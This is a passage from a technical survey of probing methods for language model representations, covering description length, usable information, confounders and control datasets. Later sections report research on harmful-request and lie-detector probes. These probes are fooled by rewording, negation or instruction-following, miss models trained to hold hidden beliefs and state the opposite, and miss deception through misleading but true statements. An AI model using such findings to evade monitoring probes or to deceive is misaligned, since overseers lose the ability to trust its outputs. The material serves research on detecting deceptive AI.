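The negative gains are harder to reconcile with the theory, because discarding context never adds information and so a true gain cannot be below zero. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the estimate is a difference between two cross-entropies, each with its own KL error, and that BERT's probe was further from its ideal than fastText's. So even with strong probes, the measured gains partly reflect how hard a probe is to train on a finite dataset. They took this as a reason to seek a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but left that work to others.

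Zhu and Rudzicz asked whether selectivity and gain favour the same probes. They showed that, measured in cross-entropy, the two criteria have errors of nearly the same form, and then ranked over 10,000 probe configurations by each. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These figures don't support their claim that the criteria "highly agree". They call the correlations on par with those between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those were only 0.06 to 0.18. Part of the derivation also treats control labels as independent of the representation, which Hewitt and Liang's labels can't be, since probes predicted most of them correctly from it. The two criteria do lead to some of the same rules of thumb, including that smaller probes are generally better.

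### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she would need $-\log_2 q$ bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability $q$. But Bob has no probe, so Alice must also convey it, directly or indirectly. The total number of bits is the description length.

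The online code pays for it indirectly. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained probe, its random seed and its training procedure, and they divide the $n$ examples into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block at the full price of $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels:

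$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} -\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is the representation of example $j$, $y_j$ is its label, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$.

In an example with eight words and four possible tags, the blocks end after the second, fourth and eighth word. A uniform code, which uses no probe, takes 2 bits per label, or 16 in all. With the online code, the first two labels take 4 bits. If the probe trained on those two gives each of the next two labels a probability of 0.5, they take 1 bit each. If the retrained probe then gives each of the last four a probability of 0.8, they take 0.32 bits each. The total is $4 + 2 + 1.3 = 7.3$ bits.

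Now suppose the labels are arbitrary, so that the probe learns more slowly. It is still at chance on the second block, at 2 bits per label, and gives each of the last four labels a probability of 0.5, or 1 bit each. The total is $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$ bits. With enough further training both probes might become equally accurate, but the arbitrary labels would still have taken more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the kind that had very low selectivity.

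| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies for real tags and control labels are less than six points apart, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits. Averaged over the 950,000 training words, that is about 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.54 per control label.

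They also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and saves bits by sending uncertain weights less precisely. The code lengths for layer 1 were similar to the earlier ones, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control labels. Training with this code also prunes the probe, so it produces a small probe without the manual search that Hewitt and Liang had done. The probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels.

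At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on the real one in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried. They call accuracy "wrong" in these cases. But accuracy is right as a measure of total information, because a static embedding determines the control label of every word seen in training, while it leaves open the real tag of an ambiguous word like "love". Codelength adds information about how regular the relation between vectors and labels is and how few examples a probe needs to find it.

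Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger dataset, probes tagged parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 95.7% from a version with random weights above its trained word vectors. The codelengths were 192 kilobits for ELMo and 294 kilobits for the version with random weights.

Description length still depends on choices made by the researcher. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code has no explicit penalty for complexity and relies instead on the learning algorithm. Changing the optimiser or the set of blocks changes the length. In the variational code, the length depends on a prior, which sets in advance which weights take few bits to send. Description length also grows with the dataset, so raw lengths from different datasets aren't comparable. *Probing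 Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) therefore reports a compression score, the length under a uniform code divided by the description length. Within one dataset, though, Voita and Titov found description length much more stable than accuracy across random seeds and probe sizes.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) change the definition of information. Their example is an intercepted encrypted message. By Shannon's definition, it is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it is almost useless to anyone else.

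They fix in advance a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any member can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](t)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the same quantity for predictors that don't see the representation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, the result includes part of the KL term that Pimentel and colleagues treat as estimation error.

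In the earlier example of a property that no plane can separate, the property holds when the first two components of a vector have opposite signs. If all four combinations of $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely, the mutual information between the vector and the property is 1 bit. The linearly usable information is 0 bits, because no linear probe can get its cross-entropy below the 1 bit that comes from guessing without the vector. If a layer multiplies the two components and stores the product, a linear probe can use the product's sign to identify the property. The linearly usable information then rises to 1 bit, although the layer has added no Shannon information. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, so deeper layers can contain more of it than the text does.

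V-usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which has no comparably practical estimator for high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that for families of limited complexity, the estimate reliably approaches the true value as the sample grows, with an error that typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses V-usable information to follow information from the context through the layers of large language models.

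### Measuring only what a baseline lacks

Subtracting a baseline's score can mislead even with a well-chosen family of probes. For example, a representation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". A static embedding used as the baseline would score higher overall because most words are unambiguous, so the subtraction would give a negative number even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

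Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the representation, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between the two scores estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Because the probe always has the baseline, a layer loses nothing by having forgotten what the baseline already provides.

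Conditional probing helps with the question about ELMo's layers that the selectivity results had reopened. With linear probes and simple subtraction of the static layer's score, layer 1 had 0.20 bits more information about coarse part-of-speech tags than the static layer, and layer 2 had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 is still ahead, as it is by description length, but about half of the original gap came from information about the word itself that layer 2 had lost. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information that seemed to decay in the upper layers was only the part available from the static embeddings. The rest persisted into deeper layers. The method made no difference for named entities or sentiment.

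### Limiting the data instead of the probe

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, concede that the earlier analysis only described what happens with unlimited data. They still consider it arbitrary to allow only linear probes. Instead, they ask how much a learner can extract after seeing a given number $N$ of labelled examples, $\mathbf{d}_N$. The learner is a probe with a prior over its weights, and its Bayesian mutual information is

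$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

Both terms are cross-entropies, which compare the learner's predictions with what actually happens, so information can be negative. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins independently, and a learner wrongly believes that they match with probability 2/3. Before seeing either coin, the learner gives each side of the second coin a probability of 1/2 and has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. After the learner sees the first coin, its loss on the second is 0.585 bits if the coins match and 1.585 bits if they don't. Each happens half the time, so the cross-entropy rises to 1.085 bits, and the first coin has given the learner −0.085 bits of information about the second.

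Something similar happened with real representations. On English dependency labels with few examples, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) gave negative information because probes overfitted their long vectors, while fastText vectors already helped. With more data, the contextual models overtook fastText, and ALBERT gave the most information in English. By this measure, the best representation depends on how many labels the probe gets.

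With unlimited data, the curve approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and usable information if it can't. How quickly the curve rises is more interesting, but that still depends on the prior and the probe's architecture, so the arbitrary choice has mostly shifted to those. The experiments use one best set of weights instead of the full Bayesian average, which makes the curves very close to ordinary learning curves.

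### When a simple probe gives absurd results

Always preferring the simpler probe fails too. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, trained linear probes under increasingly strict limits on their weights. With the simplest probes, the best representation for tagging was a one-hot encoding, which identifies each word but contains no context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which is all a one-hot vector provides. The comparison probably favors the one-hot baseline, because the researchers trained its word vectors along with the probe and didn't apply the limit to them.

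"Pareto Probing" proposes plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both. It also argues that common probing tasks are too easy. A dictionary that returns a label seen in training gets 86% of English parts of speech right, which leaves little for context to add. When probes had to predict each word's syntactic head instead, BERT did clearly better than fastText in English, scoring 0.57 against 0.40 on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity. In Marathi it did slightly worse, at 0.25 against 0.27. Pimentel and Cotterell reply that part-of-speech tagging is hard enough if the probe gets few labels.

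Zhou and Srikumar (2021) avoid choosing a classifier in *DIRECTPROBE*. They found that the same classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8% between training runs when classifying the meanings of prepositions. Their method starts with each labelled vector as its own cluster, then merges the closest clusters that share a label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. If the final number of clusters equals the number of labels, a linear classifier can fit the data. For 17 part-of-speech tags, BERT's vectors formed 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large's formed 1,487. Yet a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so a yes-or-no test of linearity can exaggerate a small departure from it.

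### Choosing a class of probes

Pimentel and colleagues are right that total information is the wrong thing to look for in a model. It is nearly the same for every layer and every network, trained or not, so differences between layers in the estimates mostly reflect how well the probes trained. Their rule about strong probes is sound for estimating that total. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". Training changes how the information is arranged, and measures of how easily a probe can extract it can detect that change.

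How much usable information a layer has about a property depends on the class of probes and the amount of training data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a layer can contain a lot of information about a property even when linear probes can use little of it. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe class as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. If linear probes do well, that supports the hypothesis that the encoding is linear, while poor results count against it but leave other encodings possible.

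The usual argument for linear probes is that the rest of the network could easily read off whatever a linear probe can. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this a decent heuristic but reports doubts about it, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have developed clearly nonlinear representations. As of August 2025, it reported no known case of this for a variable that affects the output of a pretrained large language model. Allowing every possible encoding also has a drawback. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines tests that intervene on a network's representations to see whether it carries out a given algorithm. It proves that if these tests put no limit on how the network may encode the algorithm's variables, then under mild conditions they can match any algorithm to any network. It also finds that such unrestricted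 tests produce near-perfect matches in networks with random weights.

It is therefore worth running more than one class of probe. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear and nonlinear probes to test for direction and orientation in LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The nonlinear probes were more accurate for both models, but with both classes, accuracy was higher for Qwen than for LLaMA, and Qwen's accuracy rose through layer 20 and then fell. When the ranking does change with the probe, as it did for BERT and fastText, a claim that one representation "encodes more" is incomplete without the probe and the amount of training data.

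## Is the probe reading the property it is named after?

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. If the true statements in that data are shorter than the false ones, or come from a different source, a probe for truth can score well by using length or style. Another property that correlates with the labels in this way is called a confounder. Making the probe simpler or stronger doesn't remove a confounder, which can be just as easy to decode as the intended property. Control tasks don't help much either, because they only test whether the probe has memorised individual words.

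### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe to detect harmful requests and has 1,000 labelled prompts. Most of the harmful ones contain an alarming word such as "kill" or "bomb". A few of the harmless ones do too, such as "How do I kill weeds?"

| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 |

Of the 1,000 prompts, 900 are either harmful with an alarming word or harmless without one, so a probe that detects only the words is 90% accurate. It will also be about 90% accurate on new prompts from the same source, because the same correlation holds there. But if half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones contained an alarming word, its accuracy would be 50%.

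A probe can also use both properties. Suppose one gets 890 of the 900 agreeing prompts right and 40 of the 100 conflicting ones. Its accuracy is 93%, which is higher than it could get from the words alone. But when the words and the harm conflict, its answer matches the words 60% of the time. On a test set with as many conflicting prompts as agreeing ones, it would be right only about 69% of the time. Nearly all the evidence about what the probe reads comes from the 100 conflicting prompts, so it makes sense to report accuracy on them separately.

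### Repeated items in tests of grammar

In edge probing, a standard group of tests, a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their representations alone. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets and found that almost all repeat many training items in the test set. By their count, a probe could solve 97.1% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank by remembering labels from training. The figure was 86.9% for one dataset of named entities and 3.4% for a dataset of relations between nouns.

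Their definition covers only items with a single label, but 97.1% looks too high for such items alone, since Zhang and Bowman's look-up rule scored only 89.9% on the same treebank. The count probably includes some ambiguous words.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the repeated items and retested probes on BERT, RoBERTa and versions of both with random weights. On chunking, the task of dividing a sentence into short phrases, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy on BERT and 25% on the random version. The random networks lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in eight of those. So repeated items explain part of why untrained networks had done so well in earlier studies. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that once the test data is clean, an ordinary probe can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones without using description length.

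### When each label comes from its own dataset

Researchers often probe large models for broader properties and take each class from a different benchmark. Any other difference between the benchmarks is then a confounder. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B classified the three with 100% accuracy. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe that only identified the benchmark would also have scored 100%.

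To remove the confounders, they used a regression to predict each representation from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, so they concluded that the original separation was "entirely format-driven".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each of the three types of reasoning in this dataset comes from its own benchmark. Regressing out the benchmark name therefore subtracts the average difference between the types, whatever caused it, and leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use. Accuracy would probably have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. Subtracting only the option count and the length would be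 a more informative test, which they leave for future work.

They do show that the 100% score was not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. Without αNLI, whose questions have two options instead of four, the probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so it could use differences other than the number of options. A better experiment would use questions that require different kinds of reasoning but share a format and vocabulary.

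### Harmful requests and text-only baselines

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes for harmful requests on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate. On harmful prompts from two other collections, accuracy was between 0% and 43%. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% accuracy to 0.4%, classifying nearly every harmful prompt as harmless. Random guessing would have been much more accurate, so the probe must have relied on something that these prompts shared with its harmless training examples.

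A text-only baseline helps identify this kind of problem. It is a classifier given only the words of the prompt, with nothing from inside the model. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which estimates how typical each word or short sequence of words is of each class. It scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%, so the probes' high scores on those datasets are little evidence that they read anything beyond wording.

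In the same study, GPT-4o also rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their form. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of two collections to change their form too, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrased prompts as harmless.

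The models themselves were much better at the task. When asked directly whether ordinary and harmful prompts were safe, three of them were right at least 96.5% of the time. So a probe can fail to detect harm even in a model that can recognise it.

Logistic regression and a small MLP also failed on the rewritten prompts, and Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". But all these probes learned from the same kind of data, which had few if any harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones, so better training data might have fixed the problem.

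XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests like "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones like "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words occur in both classes. Tsatsos (October 2026) used it to compare probes with text-only classifiers in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

The scores are AUCs, also called AUROCs. The AUC here is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose the probe gives three unsafe prompts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two safe prompts 0.5 and 0.2. The unsafe prompt ranks higher in five of the six possible unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't require a threshold above which the probe calls a prompt unsafe.

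| Source of the score | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

For the XSTest column, Tsatsos tested only on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. For the other column, he trained on XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes beat the text classifier by at least 0.15 on XSTest but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly read the appearance of harm.

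Even the XSTest result doesn't show that the probes read harm itself. The text classifier learned from only 450 prompts and started with no information about what words mean, while the probes could use everything the language model had learned about words. A stronger text-only classifier might close some of the gap.

### Truth and the properties that go along with it

Truth is especially hard to isolate because researchers can train a truth probe only on statements they can confidently label. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained multi-layer probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of training. The probes got 81% to 83% of statements about science right, but only 37% to 41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy that far below 50% suggests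 that the probes often judged the statement as if the "not" were missing. Adding the affirmative versions and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit such training data about as well as truth does, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. New training data can rule out some of these properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it can't rule out all of them, because researchers still need statements they can label correctly.

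They found a related problem with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains a probe without labels. CCS uses pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and it trains the probe's output $p$ to minimise the average of

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the loss is small when the probabilities the probe gives a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. On LLaMA 30B, the probes achieved a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers, their average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones, so they had mostly learned to detect negation. A low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth, because other properties can produce one too. For example,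 if most people agree about something, "most people believe this" is correct for exactly one statement in the pair.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the failure on negation comes from the model, not the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on no topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This supports the idea that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had reported stronger results in *Truth is universal* (2024), with a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

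Negation is only one possible confounder. In one test from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked "What is 7+6?" and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes from earlier work had an AUC between 0.03 and 0.39 on this test, so they usually rated false answers as more truthful than correct ones. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked every pair the wrong way round on a test about a character's false beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures to training data in which true answers were also the ones that followed instructions.

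Tests with role-play contained another shortcut. In the first version, true answers came from a helpful assistant and false ones from a persona such as a flat-earther, so a probe could use the model's instructions to tell them apart. One probe's AUC fell from 0.90 in this version to 0.33 when both kinds of answers followed the same persona's instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues remedied this by changing the training data while keeping the probe linear. They added examples in which the instructions require a wrong answer, so that obedience and truth conflict. The new probe had an AUC of 0.98 when both answers followed the same persona's instructions, and 1.00 on all three tests for specific confounders. The 1.00 scores are less impressive than the 0.98 because the researchers had designed the training data with those three confounders in mind. The result is also evidence against the view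 that shortcuts are inherent to probing.

On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes was almost perfect on all three tests but had an AUC of 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same persona's instructions. Doing well on those tests therefore does not mean that every confounder has been found.

### Predicting the representation from several properties

When several properties go together, it helps to consider them all at once. The encoding probe from *Beyond Decodability* does this by predicting a word's representation from several of its properties together. Its score is the unexplained variance:

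$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the actual representation, $\hat{h}$ is the prediction and $\bar{h}$ is the average representation. The researcher fits the regression with every property, then refits it without one of them. If the unexplained variance rises, that property accounts for variance that the others don't.

For example, suppose that an encoding probe explains 60% of the variance in the representations using word identity and part of speech together, 58% using word identity alone, and 20% using part of speech alone. Adding part of speech to word identity explains only another 2% of the variance. The other 18% that part of speech can explain could come from either property, and the encoding probe can't determine which. An ordinary probe for part of speech might still be very accurate on these representations,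 because it could rely on word identity.

In experiments on BERT, leaving out the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance, and leaving out the word vectors raised it more. *Beyond Decodability* concludes that BERT encodes grammar beyond what the words themselves provide. However, the grammatical features included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. Either could account for some of their effect, so the result is weaker evidence about parts of speech or sentence structure than it seems.

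The method also shows that a decodable property can be a very small part of a representation. In a version of the speech model wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe barely raised the unexplained variance. Speech sounds could still matter to the model, because a later layer could use a feature that accounts for very little variance.

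The encoding probe controls only for the properties the researcher thought to include. It would not have revealed the role of obedience in truth probes, for instance, unless someone had already suspected it.

### Detecting and explaining

Defenders of probes can accept most of these results and reply that a detector needs only a correlation that holds where people will use it, not an explanation. If harmful requests in some setting nearly always contain alarming words and harmless ones rarely do, a probe that responds to those words is a good detector there. Tests on new data can show that the detector works without showing that the model uses the property.

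*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

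That result is a success for detection, but it gives little evidence of how the model produces true answers, since pushing the model's representations along the shared direction made the answers slightly worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports little overlap in Gemma 2 9B between what a truth probe weighted most and what most affected the model's answers. To explain a model's behaviour, a researcher has to rule out confounders and show that the model uses the property.

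Some detectors keep working when developers update the model. Tsatsos trained probes on base models and applied them, without retraining, to later chat and reasoning versions of each model. The AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. But a threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A good AUC on new data therefore doesn't show that the old threshold will still work, and Tsatsos advises choosing a new one for each dataset.

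The defence is weakest for lies, because researchers have no labelled examples of the most important cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When the models were prompted to lie, the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 test models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Success on prompted lies was a poor guide to performance on lies that came from training, which are closer to what a safety auditor would worry about.

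A probe can also read exactly the property it is named after and still miss the behavior it is used to detect. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag those statements.

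## Does a model encode only what its task requires?

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe that really reads tense from a model's representations shows that the model's task requires tense. It might, because training rewards only what helps with the task. They trained models on data in which tense could not help, then probed them for tense.

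### How a control dataset works

The training task was natural language inference (NLI). The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A man slept on the train" entails "A man slept", contradicts "The train was empty" and is neutral about "The man missed his stop".

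Tense can matter for this task, since "She lived in Paris" doesn't entail "She lives in Paris". A control dataset rules out such cases by keeping only examples that share one value of the property. Ravichander and colleagues started from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs, and used an automatic parser to find the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense doesn't vary across these pairs, so it can't help a model choose between the three answers. They also built a dataset of 102,452 pairs with singular subjects and one of 43,178 pairs with singular objects.

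Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the probe's labels to measure how much the probe can memorise, while a control dataset changes the data the model learns from. Belinkov recommends control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences.

A model trained on fewer pairs might encode less of everything, so Ravichander and colleagues compared each control model with one trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI. They used four encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The simplest adds up the word vectors. The other three are BiLSTMs, which run one LSTM forwards and another backwards through the sentence. One averages the resulting vectors, another takes the maximum of each component, and the third keeps only the last vector. All four encoders started with pretrained GloVe vectors, which NLI training then adjusted.

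The probes had one hidden layer of 200 units and were trained on Conneau and colleagues' sentence benchmark, which has equal numbers of past-tense and present-tense sentences. No main verb in the test set appears as a main verb in the training data, so a probe can't succeed by memorising that "walked" is past tense.

### Tense was decodable without being useful

For the averaged BiLSTM, the probe decoded tense with 82.79% accuracy from the control model, which was trained only on past-tense pairs, and with 82.93% accuracy from the model trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Across all four encoders and three properties, probes were on average 0.8 points more accurate on the ordinary models than on the control models, and the difference never exceeded 2.7 points. The control models had also learned their task. On past-tense NLI pairs, the averaged BiLSTM scored 65.1% after control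 training and 63.5% after ordinary training.

So a property can be decodable from a model that had no use for it in training. The result doesn't rule out that usefulness matters, because nobody knows how much ordinary MultiNLI depends on tense. If it hardly does, neither model had much use for tense, and we would expect similar scores even if usefulness matters. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish what real datasets require.

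The control is also imperfect. On the benchmark's sentences, the labelling rules agreed with the benchmark's own labels in 89% of cases for tense and 88% for subject and object number. If one label in ten were wrong in MultiNLI too, up to a fifth of the "past-tense" pairs could contain a sentence in another tense. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the benchmark, whose labels are also automatic. One of its creators checked 200 sentences and found only 85% of the tense labels correct. Some tense differences probably remained in the control data, but far fewer than in ordinary data, and the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

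The way the benchmark splits its data rules out memorised main verbs as an explanation for the scores, but not other memorised words in the sentence, as Ravichander and colleagues claim it does. In 95.2% of the benchmark's test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. Conneau and colleagues found that a naive Bayes classifier using only which words a sentence contains was 77.7% accurate, and that its best clues to the past tense were verbs such as "sensed" and "lied". A probe could do well in the same way if the sentence vector preserves enough of the words.

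### What pretrained word embeddings contribute

These encoders had in effect been trained twice, because the GloVe vectors they use are themselves learned from which words occur together in a large body of text. Such vectors already capture tense and number, so a probe on an "NLI model" may be detecting information from GloVe that NLI training merely left in place.

To measure this, Ravichander and colleagues trained the encoders on all of MultiNLI twice, once starting from GloVe vectors and once from random ones. For the averaged BiLSTM, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.48% with GloVe and 61.40% with random vectors, a loss of about two thirds of its margin over chance. Accuracy also fell from 76.5% to 67.7% on subject number and from 72.3% to 63.9% on object number. The encoder's NLI accuracy dropped too, from 70.1% to 63.3%, so the probe may have lost some accuracy because the encoder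 was weaker overall.

Other results suggest that NLI training adds little information about tense. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, a plain average of pretrained word vectors scored 89.1% on tense. Their BiLSTM scored 89.2% with random weights and 86.7% after NLI training. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence vectors from pretrained word embeddings using only random weights, to measure how much trained encoders improve on the embeddings.

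Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the control experiment with random word vectors. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the averaged BiLSTM, next to the naive Bayes scores from Conneau and colleagues.

| Property | GloVe, ordinary data | GloVe, control data | Random vectors, ordinary data | Random vectors, control data | Naive Bayes on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 77.7 |
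| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 64.0 |

Control training again made almost no difference, and Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the models still encode properties they don't need. But with random vectors, the probes do no better than naive Bayes on number and much worse on tense. These scores could mean only that a sentence vector preserves some information about which words were in the sentence.

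### A task in which the property is pure noise

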